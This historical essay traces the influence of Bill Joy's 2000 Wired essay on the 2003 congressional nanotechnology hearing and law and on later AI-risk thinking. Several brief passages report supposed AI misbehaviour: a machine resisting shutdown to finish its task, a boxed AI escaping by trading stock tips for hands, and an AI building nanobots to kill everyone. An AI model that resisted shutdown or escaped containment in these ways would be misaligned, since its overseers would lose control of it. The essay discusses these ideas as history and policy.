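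The hearing's charter, a background paper for the committee's members, does include a paragraph on Joy. It quotes the "endangered species" sentence from *Wired* and summarizes Joy as warning of "intelligent, self-replicating, nanoscale robots". Joy had feared intelligent robots and self-replicating molecular machines mostly as separate dangers. The charter combines them, as Brödner had done in Germany, which brings them closer to the plot of Crichton's *Prey*, the subject of the next paragraph. The charter adds that many experts had dismissed Joy's forecasts as science fiction, but that his article "did energize a debate".

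Three years after the essay appeared, the people preparing a congressional hearing still saw it as the start of the debate, which is good evidence of its reach. Kurzweil went further and wrote in his testimony that the essay had partly inspired the hearing. He did not set the committee's agenda, so the charter is better evidence, but his account is consistent with it.

Kurzweil was the only person to mention Joy aloud, and he did so once, near the end of the two-hour session. In the prepared text of his opening remarks, he had written that nobody could simply relinquish nanotechnology "as suggested by Bill Joy's essay", but when he spoke, he changed this to "as others have suggested".

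A speech by David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, had prompted him. Wu said that deciding which research to allow was Congress's business. He pointed out that the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty was "nothing but a ban on experimentation", and that some people thought it had done good. This was the closest anyone on the committee came to defending relinquishment. Kurzweil replied that he favoured fine-grained relinquishment. Both his examples concerned germs: he would not fund research on how to make common flu viruses more destructive, or put the genomes of the ten most dangerous pathogens on the internet.

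The other witnesses discussed many of the same dangers without relying on Joy. Winner traced the concerns back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and quoted Crichton on a swarm of tiny computers that evolves into a "mechanical plague". Colvin began with Crichton's *Prey*. Peterson, who also cited *Engines*, responded to the case for bans and moratoria by saying that people had examined the idea more than a decade earlier and rejected it as infeasible. She argued that a country that held back would be disarming unilaterally, and that an open international project would be easier to monitor than many small ones. Most of this was already in Drexler's chapter on stopping the research.

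The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called grey goo "the most extravagant fear about nanotechnology" and said he did not share it, but he worried that the debate itself might turn into grey goo. Several other members were more concerned that the public might turn against nanotechnology as it had against genetically modified food. Colvin said the genetically modified food industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt". She wanted research on nanoparticles already in products such as sunscreen, since nobody knew whether they were harmful.

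Wu asked why a microscopic machine that copies itself should be any easier to build than a full-sized one, which nobody had managed to build. Kurzweil pointed to living cells, which already copy themselves. Peterson answered that at the molecular scale each atom is either in the right place or the wrong one, so parts can be perfect in a way that large parts never are. This suggests that a copy could be accurate, but it does not explain how anyone would build the first machine. Colvin thought that many of the proposals for building self-replicating machines were untenable.

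### Who raised superhuman machines

In the written record, Kurzweil predicted that nonbiological intelligence would vastly exceed human intelligence well before the middle of the century. But it was Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, who raised superhuman machines as a problem for Congress during the discussion. Sherman called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had produced the atomic bomb. He said that the last new level of intelligence had appeared when Cro-Magnons met Neanderthals, and wondered whether the next would be humanity's offspring or its competitor.

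Sherman then asked each witness how many years it would take for some branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26, or 2029, a year before Joy's date. Colvin said 45. Peterson, who was surprised that a congressman had asked, said 25 to 30. Winner hoped it would never happen and said the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn that its money might be paying for a successor to the human species.

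The witnesses' answers are worth very little as a forecast, because only Kurzweil among them worked on AI and Sherman had told them to choose a number large enough that nobody would hold them to it. Colvin said later in the hearing that such distant possibilities were hard to study accurately.

The exchange is more useful as evidence of where Sherman got the idea. He referred to Kurzweil's writing, recalling a forecast of roughly thirty years and the plan to reverse-engineer the brain, but did not mention Joy. The charter could not have helped him much either, because its summary covered Joy's fear of clever nanorobots but omitted his fear of computers that could outthink people.

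Kurzweil did not share Sherman's alarm. He told the committee that the outcome would be an enhanced human species, not a successor to it. The safeguards in his written testimony dealt with replicators and germs, as did those in his published reply to Joy.

### The fight over 5 percent

Sherman tried to write his concern into the bill when the committee met to amend it about three weeks later. He and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, asked the committee to reserve 5 percent of the research money for studying societal and ethical effects. The Human Genome Project had spent 3 to 5 percent of its budget this way, and both Kurzweil and Colvin had recommended following that precedent.

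The bill authorized $2.4 billion over three years, so 5 percent would have been about $120 million. Colvin had guessed that less than 1 percent of federal nanotechnology spending went to such work. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, was spending about $5 million a year on nanotechnology and had only recently set aside $500,000 of it to study environmental harm.

The committee voted the proposal down. At the hearing, Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had complained about putting "sociology and literature majors" in charge of engineers and predicted that advisory panels would give "nuts" a forum. Sherman thought the vote was shortsighted. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) quotes him asking whether people would recognize a 900-pound creature with two 50-pound brains as one of them, and whether they would play soccer with it.

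At that point Sherman was more worried about biology than computers. He doubted that engineers could make a computer "self-aware and ambitious", whereas genetic engineers started with material that already was. The Hill traced his questions to warnings from "writers such as Crichton" and from scientists it did not name. Joy could have been one of those scientists, though the article does not mention him.

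Sherman won a smaller amendment. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* reports that the committee agreed to add the implications of "nonhuman intelligence" to the bill's research on societal and ethical concerns. The bill had originally given no examples of such concerns. The House passed it on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The American Institute of Physics's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) describes almost three hours of debate that centred on possible effects on society, although nearly everyone supported the research.

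### What the law said

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153) took effect when President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December 2003. It requires the programme to ensure that people consider societal concerns as the technology develops, including the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The wording had changed since the spring, but Sherman's amendment is the obvious source.

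Another clause ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines for its responsible development. Congress listed six topics:

- "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices"
- "the release of such machines in natural environments"
- encryption
- "the development of defensive technologies"
- the enhancement of human intelligence
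- "the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence"

The inclusion of encryption in this list makes sense in light of Kurzweil's testimony. He repeated the Foresight Institute's rule against replication in a natural environment and its proposal to encrypt the instructions for copying. He also called for much more spending on defensive technologies. The first four topics therefore follow Foresight and Kurzweil closely. Joy had not proposed encryption, and he expected defences to be as dangerous as the weapons.

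Suggestions from other witnesses also appear in the law. Winner had asked for panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, and had mentioned consensus conferences, and the law lists both as ways to consult the public. Colvin wanted the government to track its spending on societal research, and the law requires an annual figure. Some of these ideas may have had other supporters, but witnesses evidently had a good chance of getting their suggestions into the text.

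The law authorizes about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology research. It does not include Joy's proposal to give up some of that research, and it does not reserve any of the money for studying the dangers. Researchers had to consider superhuman AI as one concern among many, but Congress did not say what they should do if they found it alarming.

### From molecular manufacturing to "molecular self-assembly"

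Peterson's main request at the hearing had been for unbiased physicists to hear the case for and against molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for building things with molecular machines, and decide whether it was feasible. She argued that until someone settled this, nobody could usefully study its effects on society, and fear of it would keep spreading to ordinary nanotechnology.

The House passed a version of the bill that included the study she wanted, which was not in the committee's summary of the bill as introduced. Chris Phoenix, who later wrote with Drexler about desktop factories, said the study would have covered the main technical barriers and an estimated timetable. The final law instead provides for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible for making materials and devices.

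The two phrases sound alike but mean different things. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves because of their shapes and the forces between them, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble. In Drexler's scheme, a machine holds each molecule and puts it where the design requires. Chemists had been using self-assembly for years, and Paul Holister, who edited a nanotechnology newsletter, compared the new study to one on whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

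Holister at first thought the wording was a politician's mistake. Rawstern (2003), *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, a collection of statements that its editor kept adding to until March 2004, contains the evidence that somebody changed it on purpose. Nathan Tinker, a vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, told the journalist Howard Lovy that the group had spoken to Senator John McCain's staff in the autumn and had called the study of molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines a troublesome part of the House bill. The group wanted the government to concentrate on technologies that would have a market within about fifteen years. Its newsletter then congratulated its allies because the final bill did not include an elaborate study of "Drexler style molecular manufacturing".

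Rawstern was campaigning to have the study restored, and most of the people he quotes agreed with him, but the most damaging statements come from the alliance itself. Its director, Mark Modzelewski, later ridiculed the story that a "devious cabal" had removed the study, which is hard to reconcile with earlier statements by his deputy and in the alliance's newsletter. The lobbying may not have been the only reason for the change, since Smalley and other prominent chemists had been telling officials for years that assemblers were impossible.

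The alliance did not get everything it wanted. The law still listed self-replicating machines as a danger to study, though it no longer included the study that might have shown whether anyone could build them. Holister rightly thought this absurd.

Joy may have indirectly harmed Drexler here. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who wrote about nanotechnology, thought the industry feared that talk of "spooky" technology would turn the public against its products. Joy's essay had helped make that talk famous. But none of the statements Rawstern collected mentions Joy, and by 2003 the industry also had *Prey* and the ETC Group to worry about.

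The National Research Council's 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, concluded that self-assembly works for simple materials and devices but is unlikely to be enough for complicated ones made in large quantities, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts. If each part has a 99.9 percent chance of ending up in the right place, a device with a thousand parts would come out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one with ten thousand parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Living cells overcome this problem by detecting and repairing errors.

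The council's committee then took up Drexler's proposal despite the change in wording. It accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but found that nobody could reliably predict the systems' range of chemical reactions, speed, error rates or energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to real devices. This was less than Peterson had hoped for, but much milder than Smalley's verdict that assemblers could never work. The committee's discussion of responsible development was mainly about the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment, which had been Colvin's subject.

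### Sherman's later speech and bill

Sherman kept discussing superhuman machines after most of Congress had lost interest. In December 2007 he gave a speech, *Engineered Intelligence*, at a health technology conference, and he updated the text in 2013. *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007) begins with Peterson's remark that a forecast for thirty years ahead might be wrong if it sounds like science fiction but is certainly wrong if it doesn't. She had said almost the same thing in answer to his question at the 2003 hearing. He also cites the hearing for the claim that experts agreed a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. This overstated their agreement, since one of the four witnesses had said 45 years and another had declined to give a number.

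Sherman does not name Joy in the speech, and his argument differs from Joy's. He says that intelligent computers will help to create still more intelligent ones, in "a positive feedback loop". This is Good's intelligence explosion, which Joy barely touched on. Sherman also doubts that people could keep a malevolent computer in a box, because he thinks somebody would give it hands in return for a good stock tip. Vinge had argued much the same in 1993, but Joy had not discussed it.

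Sherman's main hope was that a machine could be intelligent without being ambitious. He said that his washing machine did not mind being switched off, but his pet mouse did. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to design useful computers with no ambition and preferably no self-awareness. However, even a machine without a survival instinct may resist being switched off if it has a task to finish, because it usually has to stay on to finish it.

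Some of this resembles Joy's argument. Sherman wanted people to get the benefits of computing without creating new levels of intelligence, and then to pause and decide whether to go further, which is a narrow form of relinquishment. He also liked to recall Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, the comparison Joy had suggested to The Washington Post. But Sherman specialized in nuclear proliferation and chaired a subcommittee on it, so he could easily have thought of the comparison without Joy.

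Sherman most likely learned about superhuman machines from Kurzweil, as Joy had done five years earlier. A footnote in the speech mentions using nanobots to reverse-engineer the brain, which was Kurzweil's idea. Peterson and the hearing then gave Sherman material that he was still using a decade later. Joy's essay was one of the reasons for that hearing, so it may have helped him indirectly, but the bill, *Prey* and the fear of a public backlash were probably reason enough to hold one. Sherman may also have known the essay and seen no need to cite it, since the speech had only six footnotes.

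In the 2020s Sherman proposed a bill devoted entirely to the subject. According to his office's page, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, the bill deals with AI as a possible "creature" with its own objectives, not as a tool in human hands. It would authorize research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits. Sherman still tells the story of the Neanderthals, but he no longer expects a pause. He asks for "a few million" dollars, far less than the 5 percent he sought in 2003. He exaggerates when he claims that virtually nobody is working on catastrophic risks from AI, since several AI companies and at least one government institute employ people to do so.

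Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was writing to strangers about self-improving computers in 1996, more than three years before Joy's essay.

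## Citations, course lists and the recollections of AI safety researchers

Yudkowsky knew of Joy's proposal and used him as an example of how not to think about extinction. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, a small organization that wanted to build a superhuman machine with benevolent goals. The following spring he argued on a mailing list with someone who wanted the research to slow down. In *Keeping AI at bay*, he answered that delay would increase the danger and mentioned rogue factions, who would presumably carry on in secret. He thought Joy missed this kind of point because Joy treated a 60 percent risk of extinction and a 20 percent risk as "identical total disasters".

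Humanity survives 40 percent of the time under the first of those risks and 80 percent under the second, so people should take the second if nothing safer is available. But this comparison was slightly unfair to Joy, who wanted relinquishment because he expected it to lower the risk. He gave no figures for either course, and Yudkowsky's look like illustrations. Their real disagreement was about whether stopping would help, and Yudkowsky thought the people who wanted to slow down had to show that it would.

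Yudkowsky's message linked to a comparison of policies in his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long work that asks what design would make a machine benevolent and how its psychology would differ from a human's. Joy had not proposed any work of this kind. The Singularity Institute went on citing Joy for years, mainly as a commentator who wanted worldwide restrictions, which it thought would be hard to enforce given the large benefits of AI.

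### Bostrom's "Existential Risks"

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the field much of its vocabulary. He defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In a footnote, he wrote that the recent controversy over Joy's article had drawn attention to some of the dangers on his list, and in the acknowledgements he thanked Joy, among others, for discussions.

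In the footnote, Bostrom credited Joy with publicity, but he usually credited the arguments to other people. He warned that one malicious person with self-replicating nanobots might end intelligent life on Earth, and that governments would struggle to control the technology because it needs no rare isotopes or large factories. This is very close to Joy's main argument, but Bostrom cited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for the point about isotopes and factories. On superintelligence he cited Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and several others. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky for more on that danger, which Joy's essay does not discuss.

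In 2002, Bostrom listed the sudden ways humanity might die out in rough order of probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered disease, and accidental grey goo. Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, therefore ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above superintelligence as a threat. He also ranked accidental grey goo well below deliberate misuse, as Drexler had done since 1990.

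Bostrom and Joy disagreed sharply on policy. Bostrom thought that preventing a feasible technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, and that a single breach of a ban on destructive nanobots could be fatal. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect people from them. If assemblers would arrive five years before a working defence, developing the defence three years sooner would shorten the dangerous period as much as delaying assemblers by three years, and one country could speed up the defence alone. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help to build defences against nanobots, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He was prepared to support force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to join temporary controls on assemblers.

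An appendix discusses a topic that Joy had taken from Moravec. Bostrom imagines a future in which machine minds copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Those that spend anything on play or other "hobbies" lose out to those that only work. If property rights hold perfectly, the hobbyists' share only shrinks, but otherwise they die out. A tax on the others could save them, as Moravec's tax on robot companies was supposed to save people. Bostrom adds that a society that collected the tax would eventually lose to one that did not, so the tax would work only under a single highest authority. He refers readers to his own working paper for a fuller discussion.

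Joy may have influenced the paper more than his small place in it suggests. Scholars cite whoever made an argument first, and Joy had openly credited his sources. He and Bostrom also talked, though nobody has recorded what either learned from the other. But Bostrom had belonged to the futurist subculture since the 1990s, and he presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, so he had plenty of other ways to hear about these risks. He also complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks, which suggests he saw little sign that Joy's essay had prompted academic research on the subject.

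### Rees and Kurzweil

Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, gave civilization about even odds of surviving the twenty-first century in *Our Final Century* (2003). Like Joy, he feared what a few people, or one, could do with modern biology. He discussed Joy's call for relinquishment but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Rees could have made the larger argument without Joy, since the philosopher John Leslie, whom Joy also cites, had written a book on human extinction in 1996.

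Rees is nevertheless the most plausible link between the essay and an AI safety organization. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies AI among other dangers. The link is weak, because Rees's book was much more about germs than machines and one of the centre's other founders had learned about AI risk elsewhere.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) shows Joy's influence more visibly. Kurzweil organized much of the book around genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and used Joy's abbreviation, GNR, in chapter titles. He argued against Joy's remedy, largely by repeating his 2000 reply, which made the case for fine-grained relinquishment. The influence went both ways, since Joy had taken his fear of machines from Kurzweil's previous book. Kurzweil took a way of grouping the technologies from Joy, but he had been predicting superhuman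 machines long before they met.

### What persuaded the founders and funders

Founders and funders of AI safety organizations have often explained how they came to worry, and the best-known accounts do not start with Joy. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, credits Yudkowsky's online essays, which he read nearly a decade after Joy's essay appeared. Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, helped to start the Future of Life Institute in the United States, and became one of the field's main donors. In 1995, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, was already asking what would happen if AI succeeded, in the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig.

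Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. He has said that the performance of recent systems changed his mind. Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that he also attributes his concern to being "mildly depressed".

Several of the most famous endorsements followed the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. That August, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, shortly after the institute published an open letter on the subject. The next month Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

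Popular writers also started from Bostrom. Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, a long explainer on his blog, opens the part on immortality and extinction with a Bostrom quotation. Sceptics focused on him too. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to web developers in Zagreb, attributes the argument to Bostrom and names Musk, Stephen Hawking and many Silicon Valley investors among the people it persuaded. Fisher and Severini think Bostrom's book hugely influenced elite opinion. They are probably right, though Hawking and Russell had co-written a newspaper article about the danger a couple of months before the book appeared.

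The Zagreb talk begins with physicists in 1945 working out whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy had used this story to warn about scientists who go ahead despite such risks, and Bostrom called the first test the earliest man-made existential risk. The Zagreb speaker used it to point out that the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws involved. The story is famous, so the fact that all three used it isn't evidence of borrowing.

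Joy was also a famous technologist writing for other technologists, but his essay did not lead to new institutes or research grants on AI safety. This is probably partly because of timing. In 2000 most AI researchers thought their machines were decades from being dangerous. By 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, neural networks were improving quickly and Google had just bought DeepMind, which openly aimed to build general intelligence. Bostrom also devoted his whole book to one technology, and covered why a clever machine might be hard to control and what researchers could do about it. Readers he persuaded could start or fund a research project, whereas Joy wanted his readers to stop their work.

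Recollections are imperfect evidence, because people tend to remember what finally convinced them and forget what they read fourteen years earlier. Musk was running an internet payments company in Palo Alto when the essay appeared and could easily have heard of it, while Altman was fourteen. Less famous researchers may also have first met the idea in *Wired* and never had occasion to mention it. But if an engineer had persuaded Tallinn, Musk or Altman, they would have had good reason to name him, because citing an engineer would have made the worry sound more respectable than citing a blog or a philosopher did.

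### In the classroom

Students kept reading the essay after the press had lost interest. The readings folder for a graduate robotics class at the University of Texas at Austin included it in the autumn of 2011. The course files for ECS 188, a class on ethics and technology at the University of California, Davis, also contained the essay. In December 2010, somebody saved a nineteen-page print version for a University of Ottawa course on professional practice in computing. Instructors at MIT and Oregon State assigned the essay or had their students debate it.

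These students were the kind of readers Joy had wanted to reach. They were future engineers, mostly outside the futurist subculture, and the Texas students were learning to build robots. A class of forty that runs once a year for ten years would reach four hundred students. That is far fewer than *Wired*'s circulation, but a student with an assignment to write probably reads more carefully than a subscriber.

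A reading list shows only that an instructor thought the essay worth assigning. Some students will not have read it, and some instructors probably assigned it so that students could criticize it. It suits that purpose well because it is free, a famous programmer wrote it, and it makes a strong claim for a class to debate. The reading lists that survive come from departments that happened to leave their folders open to the public. Nobody has counted how many courses used the essay, Vinge's paper or Kurzweil's book.

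The courses are therefore good evidence that the essay stayed in circulation among computer scientists for at least a decade, though they offer little evidence that it changed anyone's mind. They also suggest that teachers mostly classified it as a text on ethics. Two of the three folders belong to courses on ethics or professional conduct, where students would have met superhuman machines as a question about an engineer's responsibilities. The exception, the Texas class, is more interesting because it kept the essay on file alongside the technical work it warned against.

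### Joy after 2001

Joy kept returning to the subject for a while. A year after the essay, CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter*, a column for graphic designers, was still discussing his views and called the essay "now infamous". Joy left Sun in 2003 and joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005, where he invested mainly in clean energy.

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil wrote an article for The New York Times criticizing the US government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they compared to publishing the design of a weapon. Withholding the genome would have been a form of fine-grained relinquishment that both men could support, applied to genetics, the only one of Joy's three technologies that already worked. They also called for a very large programme to develop defences against viruses, although Joy had argued in 2000 that defences would fail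 or be dangerous themselves.

Joy's tone had softened by the time he spoke at TED, a conference for technologists. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, summed up the message as "We Can't Pick The Future But We Can Steer It". Steering technological development is a much more modest goal than stopping it. Danaylov's site is devoted to the singularity, so at least some of the people still following Joy in 2010 were futurists already familiar with the subject.

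Joy does not seem to have taken a prominent part in the debate about the AI systems of the 2020s. He may have changed his mind, grown tired of the subject, or preferred to work on batteries. A public statement from him would have reminded people of the essay when its warning about machines had become topical.

### Calls to stop without Joy

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and other well-known scientists signed it. Their proposal looks a lot like relinquishment, though the statement includes no attribution.

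Yudkowsky had changed his position by then. In 2001 he said that people who wanted to slow down should prove that it would help. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, and his 2025 book with Soares argued for the same thing at length. His reasons were different from Joy's. He had spent two decades trying to work out how to give a machine safe goals and had concluded that nobody was close to managing it.

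A ban on superintelligence is also easier to check than the one Joy had in mind, which would have left inspectors looking for individuals. The most powerful AI turned out to need enormous numbers of advanced chips. As the physicist Richard Jones points out in Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, factories in Taiwan make these chips with tools from the Netherlands, so inspectors could start with a small number of sites. Inspections would not help once somebody had copied a finished system, but the need for chips makes training one more like enriching uranium than writing a computer virus.

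Historians of AI forecasting also give Joy little attention. Fisher and Severini start with Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They then discuss the mathematician John von Neumann, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom, but not Joy. This is reasonable, because they trace how people came to believe that AI would transform society and leave aside whether the result would be good. Joy took that belief from Kurzweil and Moravec. A history of warnings would have more reason to include him.

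Fisher and Severini also describe how quickly politicians can respond to a warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Hinton and many other researchers signed. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited AI developers' alarm when he proposed steps towards international control. Joy's warning took three years to get a paragraph in a congressional background paper, but he was writing alone about machines that did not exist, while the 2023 warning came from a large group of people who were building the technology that worried them.

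### Did the essay stop nanotechnology?

Some of the most detailed recent discussion of Joy comes from people who think the public worries too much about technology. Pethokoukis's *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* treats Joy's essay as the symbolic end of 1990s optimism. He notes that the Nasdaq peaked the same spring, and that people rediscover the essay from time to time, including Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Pethokoukis does not think Joy was prescient, because nanomachines remain science fiction, gene editing seems to him more promising than scary, and AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate when he wrote.

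Pethokoukis does think Joy may have succeeded in one way. The federal nanotechnology programme never pursued Drexler's molecular machines, and Pethokoukis suggests this was possibly because of the fears Joy had spread. To show what the world may have lost, he quotes the economist Eli Dourado, who reckoned that even a 1 percent chance of doubling the world's output would make it worth about a trillion dollars to bring nanotechnology forward by one year. The arithmetic is sound, since the world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and 1 percent of another $100 trillion is $1 trillion. But the same method can also support Joy's argument. If there were a 1 percent chance that nanotechnology would kill everybody, the expected loss would be about 80 million lives.

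People at the time believed the essay mattered. The introduction to *Drexler Smalley Debate*, the 2003 exchange between Drexler and Smalley in Chemical & Engineering News, named Joy's essay and Crichton's *Prey* as notable examples of how the darker side of nanotechnology had entered the public mind. But Smalley and the nanotechnology industry's lobbyists also had reasons for opposing Drexler's machines that did not depend on Joy.

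Jones, like Pethokoukis, sees close to zero progress towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology, and he thinks American scientists treated Drexler unfairly. But he has a better objection, which is that American academic politics had no force in Europe, Korea, Japan or China. J. Storrs Hall, an old member of Drexler's circle, has said that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough. Soft Machines argues that if this were true, somebody outside the United States would have spent the money. This is hard to answer, unless governments everywhere followed the same American chemists.

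### Grey goo as a precedent for AI

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, the science writer Philip Ball uses Joy's essay to warn against believing Silicon Valley about AI. He finds Joy's fears remarkably similar to those of technology leaders who now say that AI may soon surpass people and decide they are expendable. He compares the role of grey goo in the late 1990s to that of superintelligent AI today, and argues that because the nanobots never came, readers should not be fooled again by the same kind of "magical thinking".

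Ball is right that the forecasts for nanotechnology failed, and he has chosen a good example. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that in the 2020s, nanotechnology-based manufacturing devices would be able to make almost any physical product. People who trusted that forecast have some reason to be careful about his other forecasts.

But Ball overstates the resemblance. He writes that nanotechnology was Joy's main worry and that robots were only part of what had spooked him. Joy's alarm began with Kurzweil's thinking machines, and he gave them at least as much attention as grey goo. Readers' letters in *Wired* discussed machines about twice as often as nanotechnology. Joy made two forecasts about machines that might displace people, and only the one about molecular machines has clearly failed. AI systems now do a good deal of intellectual work, while molecular assemblers still do not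 exist.

That difference makes nanotechnology a weaker precedent for whether AI will work. It leaves open whether AI will kill anybody, because a technology can arrive on schedule and turn out to be manageable. Experts have also wrongly dismissed technologies that later worked. Time's *the dark side of science* calls a plague of runaway nanobots unlikely but not impossible, and recalls that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed practical nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The first reactor ran nine years later. The nanotechnology and nuclear cases do not settle much about AI.

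In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls AI extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Some companies have repeated it, but Good, Vinge and Joy all worried about superhuman machines before there was an AI industry to promote, and Joy's colleagues were mostly annoyed with him.

Jones connects nanotechnology and AI through the people interested in both. In 2005 he spoke at a Foresight Institute weekend in San Francisco, where he met Drexler, Merkle and Hall, along with dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the defence world and "the odd congressman". Most of them expected Drexler's machines to bring abundance and an end to ageing, and intelligent machines to merge with people or surpass them. Twenty years later, he writes, much the same beliefs are close to dominant among the richest people in Silicon Valley. Meanwhile, bloggers on sites such as Less Wrong, which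 Yudkowsky founded, had begun to explore the dangers of the singularity. Jones does not mention Joy, and in his account the ideas spread because the people who already held them became rich and influential.

Grey goo has also become part of the argument about AI. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky, describes a superhuman AI that works out how to build molecular machines and uses them to kill everyone. *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, examines whether this is possible. The bacteria would be made of diamond-like material and copy themselves using sunlight, much like the artificial organisms Drexler imagined in 1986. Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a machine cleverer than people would find something at least as effective. If Jones is right about the chemistry, the machine would have to use another method, and an engineered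 disease is an obvious one.

Drexler does not appear to have replied to Ball directly, but he had already given a kind of answer. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler (2024) argues that deep learning has produced breakthroughs in protein engineering and so opened a path to molecular machinery, the same route he proposed in *Engines of Creation*. On this view, the nanotechnology forecasts were early, and AI may finally make them come true. The point about proteins is fair, since researchers can now design them far more easily than in 1986, but the later steps from proteins to a machine that can build almost anything are still missing.

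*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* also compares the two technologies, but it doesn't claim that nanotechnology failed or that AI will. It focuses on the nanotechnology that governments actually funded, in which small particles behave differently because so much of the material is surface. Gold, for example, hardly reacts in bulk but is a highly active catalyst as a nanoparticle. Real effects like this made predictions of a trillion-dollar industry believable, but people now rarely use the word "nanotechnology". This may be a more useful precedent for AI than grey goo, because the technology worked and still disappointed people.

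Drexler's supporters have not given up on the original plan. In *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, an internet forum thread, a participant quotes researchers who say they have controlled both the position and the chemistry of a reaction while building carbon structures mechanically. A tool that reliably releases its carbon would answer part of Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, but it would still be far from an assembler. The participant worried about getting carried away and asked Gemini, Google's AI, to assess the work. Gemini listed the resolution of the dispute between Drexler and Smalley among the work's strengths.
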